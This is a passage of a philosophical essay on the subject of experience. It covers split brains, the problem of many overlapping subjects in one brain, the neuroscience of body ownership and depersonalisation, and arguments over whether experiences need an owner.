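The nature of the parts does not seem to matter either, because a pair of carrots or neurons is no better a candidate for a subject of experience. Finally, a structure exists only while its parts are suitably arranged, unlike a pair, which exists however far apart its members are. The two people in McCartney's skull form a structure, but Barnett thinks it feels nothing.

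A natural reply is that two people lack the right organisation, which might require billions of parts of the right kind with the right connections. Barnett anticipates this with cases that combine these features. In one, adapted from Peter Unger and Arnold Zuboff, surgeons separate someone's neurons until each is in its own container, miles from the others. Radios carry the signals between them, so the system controls the body as before. On Mondays, a person takes each neuron's place and operates its radio. Barnett thinks it absurd that you could be this system on a Monday, when it consists of people, and no less absurd on any other day. He then imagines goggles that would show McCartney's intact body as particles scattered through mostly empty space. The body would look like a galaxy, and Barnett thinks that calling it conscious would seem just as absurd.

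These cases are convincing only if people's reactions to them are reliable. The goggles reveal the particles but make it harder to notice their organisation, which the reply was about. Someone looking at a printed page through a powerful microscope would see fibres and ink but no sentence, although the sentence would still be there. Leibniz's version has the same weakness. He imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception.

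Barnett's argument causes more trouble for functionalists such as Putnam, who thought that what a mind is made of does not matter. Putnam also ruled that nothing that feels pain can have parts that separately feel pain, because he did not want a swarm of bees to count as one sufferer. Barnett shows that if, as these two claims imply, a system of people cannot be conscious however they are organised, and replacing the people with neurons makes no difference, then a system of neurons cannot be conscious either.

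A functionalist should therefore drop Putnam's rule about bees. *Combining Minds* (Roelofs, 2015) defends the possibility that Putnam excluded, that a composite being could be conscious because of the consciousness of its parts and the relations among them. An identity theorist can keep the rule and say that what a system is made of matters.

Barnett (2008) had earlier made a weaker claim in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, that people's ordinary *conception* of a conscious being requires it to be simple. He thinks this explains why zombies seem possible and why neural activity seems unable to explain experience. Physicalists could welcome this explanation because, as Barnett accepts, strong evidence that conscious beings have parts would also be a reason to distrust all these intuitions.

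The dependence of mental life on the brain is evidence of that kind, but Barnett does not think it is strong enough. Even if everyone knew that people's heads were full of little men whose activity matched their mental states, he doubts that anyone could seriously believe they *were* a system of little men. Perhaps no one could, but people who had discovered this would have good reason to question their old ideas about what can be conscious.

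### A simple soul with a divided brain

People who believe in simple souls, which have no parts, have to explain split-brain patients. If a patient has two streams of consciousness, it is hard to see how both could belong to one such soul. McMahan argues that a soul extends only as far as what it is conscious of, so a single soul cannot have a divided consciousness.

Hershenov and Taylor, in *Split Brains*, reply that this assumes thoughts in one soul must be combined because nothing in the soul separates them. They believe that the soul depends on the brain for every thought, including any thought that combines two others. Suppose activity in one hemisphere gives the soul the thought of a key, and activity in the other gives it the thought of a ring. The soul can think of a key ring only if the two hemispheres interact. After the operation, it has both thoughts but cannot combine them. They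 compare this to forgetting. A man who cannot recall a name today has the same soul he had when he knew it.

This makes belief in a simple soul consistent with the experiments, but it weakens one of the main reasons for that belief. If a soul can have two thoughts without having them together, its simplicity cannot explain why its thoughts are united at other times. On Hershenov and Taylor's own account, as on a reductionist's, connections in the brain determine whether thoughts are united.

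Hasker thinks split-brain experiments are a serious problem for Descartes' kind of soul. In his view, a working brain generates a non-physical subject, whose consciousness can divide when a surgeon divides the brain. But in *Creation, bugs, and emergence*, Hasker (2021) also holds that the subject of consciousness must be simple, and it is not clear how something without parts could divide.

### Eighty-six billion overlapping subjects

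Reductionists have to explain why a brain supports only one subject. Everyone loses a neuron now and then without losing consciousness. If a whole brain is enough for a conscious subject, the same brain without one neuron is presumably enough too. But the other neurons are already in the head, doing almost exactly what they would do if that one died. If they would make up a subject after its death, it is hard to see why they do not already make up a second subject, in addition to the one the whole brain makes up.

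The same reasoning applies whichever neuron one leaves out. A brain with *N* = 86 billion neurons contains *N* sets that leave out one neuron and *N*(*N* − 1)/2, or about 3.7 × 10²¹, sets that leave out two. The problem of too many thinkers, which Olson raised about a person and her animal, therefore also arises within the brain, on a much larger scale.

Unger first described a puzzle of this kind in 1980, using clouds. The droplets thin out gradually at a cloud's edge, so a boundary that includes one more droplet is as good as one that leaves it out. Each boundary encloses something just like a typical cloud, so where people see one cloud, there seem to be either a great many or none.

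Finding more subjects of experience than we expected would matter more than finding extra clouds, because each subject might suffer. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, reports that Unger found the idea of billions of "experiencings" in one head "incredible", "absurd" and "disturbing". If each counted separately, a single toothache would hurt billions of subjects, and treating it would do far more good than people suppose.

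According to Hershenov and Taylor, this puzzle turned Unger from materialism to dualism. He proposed that all the overlapping bodies in one place share a single soul. Hershenov and Taylor agree that this would solve the counting problem, but ask why each half of an undivided brain does not already have its own soul, if each would have one after a transplant. They answer that God normally gives a person one soul and would create another if surgeons put the halves in different bodies. Anyone who does not believe that God creates souls needs a different solution.

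### Blackmon's argument from surgery

Blackmon, a philosopher at San Francisco State University, accepts the billions of minds. He assumes that a physical thing's experiences depend only on that thing's own physical properties, and not on what surrounds it. He then argues from patients who have lost a hemisphere:

1. For some patients, there is something it is like to lose a hemisphere.
2. This consists of an experience of interacting with that hemisphere, followed by an experience of not interacting with it.
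3. The experience of interacting depends only on some part of the brain that will survive, because the lost hemisphere does not interact with itself.
4. Therefore the surviving hemisphere, or part of it, already had experiences before the operation.

Doctors can produce a temporary version of such a loss with the Wada test, which helps them plan epilepsy surgery. They inject a barbiturate into the artery that supplies one side of the brain and test the patient's language and memory while the other side is awake. When the drug wears off, they repeat the procedure on the other side. Since either hemisphere could stay awake alone, Blackmon concludes that an ordinary brain has at least three minds: one for each hemisphere and one for the whole.

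The same argument applies to a small stroke or the death of a single cell, which is how Blackmon arrives at billions of minds. Puccetti had argued that everyone has two minds, one in each hemisphere, but most of the minds Blackmon proposes share nearly all their neurons. Blackmon also concludes that surgeons who remove a hemisphere may be ending the existence of a conscious being, one that perhaps took part in the decision to operate.

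His third premise is doubtful. If half the members of a choir leave, it is still the same choir, but it does not follow that the remaining half was already a choir of its own. Similarly, the patient might be a single subject who once had a whole brain and now has half of one.

Blackmon's starting assumption gives him a more direct argument. If a detached hemisphere is conscious, then anything physically identical to it must be conscious too, whatever it is attached to. An attached hemisphere differs from a detached one because signals from the other side change what its neurons do. But one neuron makes very little difference to the rest of the brain, so someone who shares Blackmon's assumption would find it hard to deny that the rest is conscious.

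Blackmon also responds to the view that a hemisphere is a person only when it works alone. If that were true, a person would have to come into existence during a Wada test as the drug took effect and disappear as it wore off.

Nagel thought that once people counted more than one mind in a brain, they would have no good place to stop. Blackmon replies that nobody knew how little brain a mind needs anyway, so his view did not create that uncertainty. This reply is fair, but he still has to say which of the billions of subjects in a person's head is that person.

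### One subject, many or only the maximum

A less extravagant answer is to count subjects the way people count clouds. A hiker who says there is one cloud in the sky is right, because she counts things that overlap almost completely as one. Sets of neurons that differ by a single neuron could count as one subject in the same way. They could also share one toothache, as a car and its door can share one dent, so there need not be billions of separate pains.

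This works well for sets that share nearly all their neurons, but not for the two hemispheres, which share none. It also has no clear limit, because removing one neuron at a time can take us from the whole brain to the left hemisphere, with each set almost identical to the one before it.

Integrated information theorists have a rule that would limit the number of subjects in a brain. They use Φ (phi) for how strongly a network as a whole influences itself. Under their exclusion rule, a network is conscious only if no overlapping network has a higher Φ. Suppose the network that gives rise to a woman's experience has the highest Φ in her brain. The same network without one neuron has a lower Φ, so it is not a second subject, although it might become the only one if that neuron died.

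Koch applied this rule to split brains at a conference in March 2026, and his abstract appears in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). To use invented numbers, if Φ is 10 for the connected cortex and 6 for each hemisphere alone, the patient has one mind. As the surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, Φ for the whole cortex falls. At 6.1 there is still one mind, but at 5.9 each hemisphere has a higher Φ than the whole, so there are two.

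Koch predicts that at some point in the operation, cutting just a few more fibres turns one mind into two. He thinks patients with a complete cut have two minds, and that BT, who kept about a centimetre of fibres, still has one. The rule also lets integrated information theorists answer Puccetti, because it implies that neither half of a healthy brain has its own mind as long as the connected whole has a higher score.

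BT's success in the tests fits this prediction but does not test the rule of exclusion. Anyone who thinks that a mind needs good communication between its parts would expect the same result. So would Blackmon, who could attribute it to billions of overlapping minds working well together. Nobody has calculated Φ for a whole human brain, so nobody knows how many fibres a surgeon would have to cut. Edward de Haan, who spoke in the same session as Koch, maintained that even a complete cut does not necessarily create two conscious agents.

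Koch bases the rule on the principle that every experience is definite. But two overlapping networks could each have a definite experience, so the principle does not seem to imply that only one of them is conscious.

The rule also contradicts Blackmon's assumption, because it makes a hemisphere's consciousness depend on what the hemisphere is attached to. The surgeon's last few cuts might change very little inside the left hemisphere, yet they would turn it from part of a subject into a subject. Some properties do depend on surroundings. A hilltop becomes an island when the sea rises around it, even if nothing on the hilltop has changed. It is harder to believe that feeling pain could depend on surroundings in this way.

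## Does a neural account leave out whose experience it is?

Even if neuroscientists knew that a woman's brain supported exactly one subject of experience, a list of everything her neurons were doing would not include the word "mine". Some philosophers think a neural account therefore leaves out whose experience it is. Whether they are right depends on what it means for an experience to belong to someone, because people use "ownership" for at least three things:

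- *Having a subject.* Someone has the experience. The ache in the woman's shoulder is hers and not her neighbour's.
- *The feeling that a thought or experience is one's own.* The woman normally takes her thoughts to be hers without having to check.
- *The feeling that a body part is one's own.* Her hand feels like part of her, and the glove on it does not.

To someone who wakes up with a numb arm, the arm may feel like an object in the bed, but she is still the one having that experience. So a feeling of ownership can disappear while the subject remains. Neuroscientists have learned a good deal about feelings of ownership, especially of the body. Philosophers disagree mainly about what it is for an experience to have a subject.

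### The rubber hand

*Rubber hands 'feel' touch that eyes see* (Botvinick and Cohen, 1998) introduced the best-known way of changing what feels like part of the body. A participant looks at a rubber hand while a screen hides her own. An experimenter strokes both hands with brushes at the same time. Most people soon feel the touch on the rubber hand, and the hand begins to feel like their own. If the strokes are out of sync, the illusion weakens or disappears.

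*Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception by modulating the temporal integration* (D'Angelo, Lanfranco and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely in time the touches have to match. Robots tapped the rubber hand and the hidden hand six times over 12 seconds, with delays of up to half a second between the two. After each round, the participant said whether the rubber hand had felt like her own. The researchers fitted a bell curve to the "yes" answers and used its standard deviation to measure how much delay a person tolerated.

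They suspected that this depended on alpha waves, a rhythm of roughly ten cycles a second in the brain's electrical activity. Among 46 people, those with slower alpha waves over the parietal cortex tolerated longer delays (correlation −0.65). The team then tried to change the rhythm in 30 people by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp. The measure of tolerance was 208 milliseconds with a current of 8 cycles a second, 165 with sham stimulation and 138 with 13 cycles a second.

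The team proposes that a brain with a slower rhythm samples sight and touch less often, so it is more likely to treat mismatched signals as having one cause. The current had a similar effect when participants judged only whether sight and touch were simultaneous. The rhythm therefore seems to affect the timing of perception quite generally, and the feeling of owning a hand depends on that timing.

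Participants might also report what they think the experimenter wants. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* (2020), Lush and colleagues tested 353 people and found that those who responded more to hypnotic suggestion gave the illusion higher ratings. Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion* (2022). They found that suggestibility accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings whether or not the strokes matched, but did not predict the difference between the two conditions. Even the least suggestible quarter of participants reported the illusion.

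Lush and Seth (2022) argued in *Reply to* that participants' expectations probably explain at least part of what they report. Expectations may help explain the overall level of the ratings, but they less easily explain the gradual effect of delay, since participants would have to guess how much weaker the illusion was supposed to be at each delay.

Whether a hand feels like one's own also affects one's awareness of touch, according to *Body ownership gates tactile awareness by reshaping the somatosensory functional connectivity* (Pisoni, Fossataro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers induced the rubber hand illusion and then touched either the rubber hand or the real one.

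People can feel that they own two bodies and still be a single subject. *Double body effect induced by integrating proprioceptive-vestibular and visual information* (2025) describes experiments in which participants felt that they owned two virtual bodies but still seemed to themselves to be in only one place. Depending on the experiment, their point of view was between the two bodies, was behind them or switched from one to the other.

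### Alien thoughts and unreal experiences

Some people with schizophrenia say that certain thoughts in their minds are not their own and that someone else has put them there. Psychiatrists call this thought insertion. The philosopher John Campbell suggests that people normally keep track of how each thought arises from their other beliefs, wishes and memories. If this monitoring fails, a thought seems to come from nowhere, and the patient concludes that it came from someone else.

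A patient's report that a thought feels alien is consistent with three explanations. Ordinary thoughts may come with a feeling of being one's own, which the patient has lost. Madden points out that the patient may instead have an extra feeling, of intrusion, that healthy people never have, or may have quite normal experience but irrational beliefs about it.

In depersonalisation, people feel detached from themselves or from what is happening to them. Damage in several parts of the brain can apparently cause it. *Depersonalization‐ and derealization‐like phenomena of epileptic origin* links it to epileptic activity in the premotor cortex, which combines sight, touch and other signals from the body. *Depersonalization and derealization as sequelae of a temporal lobe lesion* describes a 68-year-old woman whose lung cancer had spread to her left temporal lobe. Her symptoms began around the time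 the tumour appeared on a scan. They went away when her doctors raised her dose of a steroid that reduces swelling, and came back when the dose fell and her illness worsened.

### Stimulating the anterior precuneus

Another patient, who had epilepsy, led researchers to a more precise location. He told the Stanford neurologist Josef Parvizi that during his seizures he felt "like an observer to conversations that are happening in my mind", according to WGCU (2023). His seizures started in the anterior precuneus, a small area in each half of the brain, on the surface that faces the other half.

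In *Causal evidence for the processing of bodily self in the anterior precuneus*, Lyu, Parvizi and colleagues (2023) studied this man and eight other people with epilepsy. Surgeons had already placed electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures began. Scientific American's *How the Brain Creates Your Physical Sense of Self* explains that the other eight had seizures that started outside the area being studied, so the tissue there was probably healthy. The researchers passed small currents through one electrode site at a time and asked the patients what they noticed.

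All nine patients reported changes in how they sensed their body or its place in space when the current reached certain sites in the anterior precuneus. Goldman (2023), in *Where in the brain is my sense of self?*, writes that three described clear depersonalisation. Patients typically felt they were floating when the current was on the right and falling when it was on the left. None had an out-of-body experience, in which people seem to see themselves from above. They still felt they were inside their bodies.

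*Spatial localization of anterior precuneus for bodily self validated with brain stimulation* (2023) reports that stimulating nearby areas did not have these effects. The sites that produced them showed no particular response when patients recalled events from their lives. These sites were also outside the default-mode network, though closely connected to it. Lyu told *Scientific American* that the brain therefore has separate systems for the bodily self and for a "narrative self" based on memory.

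The study had only nine patients and relied on their own reports. Henrik Ehrsson, who took part in both the robot experiment and the reanalysis of suggestibility, called the findings "original and highly interesting" but recommended adding behavioural tests.

In a much larger study, released as a preprint in August 2026, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) analysed the effects of stimulating 660 sites in and around the precuneus and the neighbouring cingulate cortex in 63 people (*Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*). They discarded effects that could not be reproduced or that patients also reported when no current was flowing. Stimulation caused a simple sensation or movement at about 16% of the sites. At about 13%, it caused a more complex experience, such as floating, detachment, or a sense of foreboding together with a determination to face what was coming.

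Sites only millimetres apart could have quite different effects. To find out why, the team compared sites that produced an effect with sites within 5 millimetres that produced none. The responsive sites had stronger connections with the posterior insula, an area deep in the side of the brain that receives signals from the body. This result is clearest for simple sensations, because the complex experiences were too varied to analyse in the same detail. The study came from the same laboratory and reused some earlier data, so it extends the 2023 findings but does not independently confirm them.

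Researchers have also looked for structural differences in the precuneus in people with dissociative seizures, which resemble epileptic ones but have a different cause. *The role of the precuneus in dissociative seizures* (2025) found apparent links between the structure of this area and patients' sense of self, but they were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

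Goldman presents the precuneus as part of the system behind the "I" and locates the "me" in the default-mode network. This is misleading if "I" means the subject of experience. The first patient said that during a seizure everything seemed to be "not happening to me", but he could describe his seizures because he was the one who went through them. The current and the seizures changed how he experienced himself, but the experiences were still his.

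### A model of the self

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger offers a general explanation of such feelings in *Being No One* (2003). He thinks the brain builds a model of the organism it belongs to, including its body, its position and some of its mental states, and uses this model to control what the organism does. Because a person cannot observe the processes that build the model, she doesn't experience it as a model, and simply seems to herself to be someone. This account fits well with the rubber hand illusion, in which the model includes a hand that is not part of the body, and with depersonalisation, in which the model is disturbed.

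Metzinger goes further and concludes that there are no selves, only models of selves. The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi objects that experience is first-personal before anyone forms an idea of herself. When a woman tastes coffee, she has the taste from her own point of view from the start, and doesn't need to work out that she is the one tasting it. Zahavi calls this feature "mineness" or "for-me-ness", and thinks it amounts to a minimal self. He argues that even thought insertion does not remove it, because a patient who complains of someone else's thoughts is complaining that they occur in *his* mind, though he has lost the sense of having produced them.

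Zahavi is right that a model cannot make an experience someone's own merely by representing it that way, since people with depersonalisation still have their experiences. But his minimal self is a feature of experience, so it does not show whether a brain, an animal or a soul has the experience. Even someone who thinks that nothing has the experience could accept much of his description.

Metzinger's conclusion also goes further than his evidence, because a model can represent something real, as a map of a town does. He could reply that the brain's self-model fits nothing real, because no simple inner self corresponds to it. Madden considers an example that might seem to support Metzinger. An army tricks children into guiding a missile by letting them play a game in which they fly a cartoon bird to its nest. Steering the bird turns the missile, but a child who thinks "that bird has yellow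 feathers" is not thinking about a missile. Perhaps the brain's self-model similarly controls a human body while depicting a character who does not exist.

Madden answers that the children know nothing about the missile, whereas people know a great deal about the human beings they are. Balance, memory, the sense of where one's limbs are and remarks that begin with "you" give them this knowledge. A better comparison is the icon on a car's satellite navigation screen. If the driver zooms in far enough, the icon may mark a point above the engine, but it still represents the whole car. A person who feels that she is located just behind her eyes may likewise be a whole animal with a slightly inaccurate idea of where she is.

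Explaining a feeling of ownership therefore doesn't show whether an owner exists. A rubber hand can feel like part of someone's body when it isn't, and people can feel that nothing is happening to them when something is. Whether experiences need an owner is a separate question.

### Experiences without an owner

Hume found only particular perceptions when he looked inward, and concluded that a mind is a bundle of perceptions linked by cause and effect. Parfit defended a similar view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He accepted that people exist and have experiences, but thought that a life could be described completely without saying so. Instead of "she had a toothache and decided to see a dentist", an impersonal description could mention a toothache, a decision that the toothache caused, and the brain and body on which both depended. The eighteenth-century physicist Georg Lichtenberg had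 similarly suggested that Descartes' followers should say "it is thinking", as one says "it is lightning", instead of "I am thinking".

Most people find it hard to believe that an experience could exist without anyone to have it. In Alice's Adventures in Wonderland, the Cheshire Cat fades until only its grin is left, which is absurd because a grin is something that a face does. If an experience is like a grin, it needs a subject. But it may instead be like a flash of lightning, which needs the right physical conditions but no object that does the flashing. Madden uses this comparison to show that someone can deny that experiences have owners without believing that a toothache could float about in empty space.

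The German philosopher Moritz Schlick tried to explain why people believe that experiences have owners. He observed that experiences depend on one particular body. If its eyes close, the view disappears, and if something hits its foot, there is a pain. He thought people mistake this causal connection for a deeper kind of ownership. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson replied in *Individuals* (1959) that Schlick had assumed the ownership he was trying to explain away. Other people have experiences too, so only *my* experiences depend on this body. Strawson thought that we can pick out a particular experience only as the experience of a particular person, so we need the idea of an owner before we can say which experiences depend on which body.

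One answer identifies experiences by their causes. A neuroscientist could identify an ache as the one that certain activity in the brain in bed four produced at noon, without mentioning whose ache it was. An identity theorist could go further and say that the ache *is* that activity.

This answer is a problem for Schlick because he wanted to report a discovery about experience, and it is no discovery that the experiences this brain causes depend on this brain. He can avoid the problem by grouping experiences by how they affect one another. For example, a sight leads to a memory of that sight, and a pain leads to a wish that it would stop. It is then a discovery that all the experiences in such a group normally depend on the same body. As Madden notes, this would also allow for exceptions. If someone felt pain in one body and saw through the eyes of another, there could still be one group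 of experiences that depended on two bodies. In a split-brain patient, there might be two groups that depend on one body.

So Strawson was wrong if he thought nobody could identify an experience without naming its owner. But this does not prove that an experience can exist without an owner. A police officer can identify a punch by where and when it landed, even though someone must have thrown it.

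The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore gave a reason to think that seeing, like punching, requires someone who does it. He distinguished what a person sees from the person's seeing of it. A red book does not contain the person looking at it, but *seeing* the book may be a relation that requires both the book and a viewer. If so, Hume failed to find himself because he searched among the things he was aware of. Madden adds that introspection might then imply that a subject exists without revealing what kind of thing it is.

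Animalists, defenders of the brain view and E. J. Lowe can all accept Moore's argument. Lowe holds in *Non-Cartesian Substance Dualism* that mental states are states of a person, and that the person is not an organism, although her body is one. If Moore is right, a purely neural description still has to include a subject, but it may already do so by referring to a brain or an animal.

### Why is this brain mine?

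Someone could accept that every experience has a subject and that the subject is an animal with a brain, and still feel that something is missing. Nagel imagined a complete scientific description of the world and everyone in it. It would include a person with Nagel's name, body and history, but it would leave out "which of the various persons in the world I am".

Himma (2010), in *Explaining why this body gives rise to me qua subject*, turns a related question into an argument for the soul. Himma, a philosopher at Seattle Pacific University, asks why the body of his mother's first child gave rise to *him* and not to someone else. The argument runs roughly as follows:

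1. There could be two planets, billions of light years apart, that were exactly alike down to the random movements of their molecules.
2. You would have a twin on the other planet whose brain always did just what yours did, but the twin would be a different subject.
3. So what happens in a brain does not determine which subject it gives rise to.
4. If people's mental lives depended wholly on what happened in their bodies, it would.
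5. Therefore physicalism is false, and the best alternative is that each subject is a soul.

Himma thinks the argument also refutes Hasker's view that the brain generates the soul. In his acknowledgements, he thanks several philosophers, including Kim and Chalmers, for helping with the argument, though they did not find it compelling.

A physicalist can accept that you and your twin have separate experiences even though your brains are exactly alike. They are still two brains, made of different atoms in different places. Similarly, if two identical kettles boil at the same moment, nobody needs a non-physical ingredient to explain why each produces its own steam. The physicalist claims that the same kind of brain activity produces the same kind of experience, and it does on both planets. Whose experience it is can depend on which brain is active.

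Himma could reply that this explains why there are two subjects, but not why you are this one. The usual response is that "I" refers to whoever uses it. Each twin says "I am here", and each is right. The word "now" works in a similar way. A complete history of the universe could include every event and its date, but not which date is today. Someone who checks a calendar and learns that it is Friday has learned something useful, but she hasn't discovered an event missing from the history. Likewise, a person who wakes up with amnesia and learns that she is the woman in bed four has found her place in a description that already included her.

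This response deals well with the question of which person I am, but Nagel thought that it did not solve the puzzle. Many people share his feeling that it is remarkable to be this particular person. They seem able to imagine that the same body and brain had grown up but somebody else had the experiences. If that is possible, the physical facts leave something out.

Madden doubts that such imaginings show what is possible. A mother who has told her children not to open the door comes home, and they let her in. "I could have been the wolf!" she says. She means that the one at the door could have been a wolf, not that she could have been born one. In the same way, someone who imagines being Spinoza may be imagining only that Spinoza is looking out from a certain point of view. Someone who imagines a stranger behind her own eyes may similarly be picturing her life from the inside and giving the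 person who lives it another name. This explains the feeling without supposing that a different subject could have had her brain, though it does not prove that none could.

If the same body could have had a different subject, souls would explain how, because God or nature could have joined another soul to it. But they would not answer the question that led Himma to them, because one can ask why *this* soul's experiences are mine just as one can ask why this brain's are. The natural answer is "because I am this soul", but an animalist can equally say "because I am this animal". Souls also raise the further question of why this soul has this brain. For Himma's twins, nothing about the two brains could explain why each soul had the one it did.
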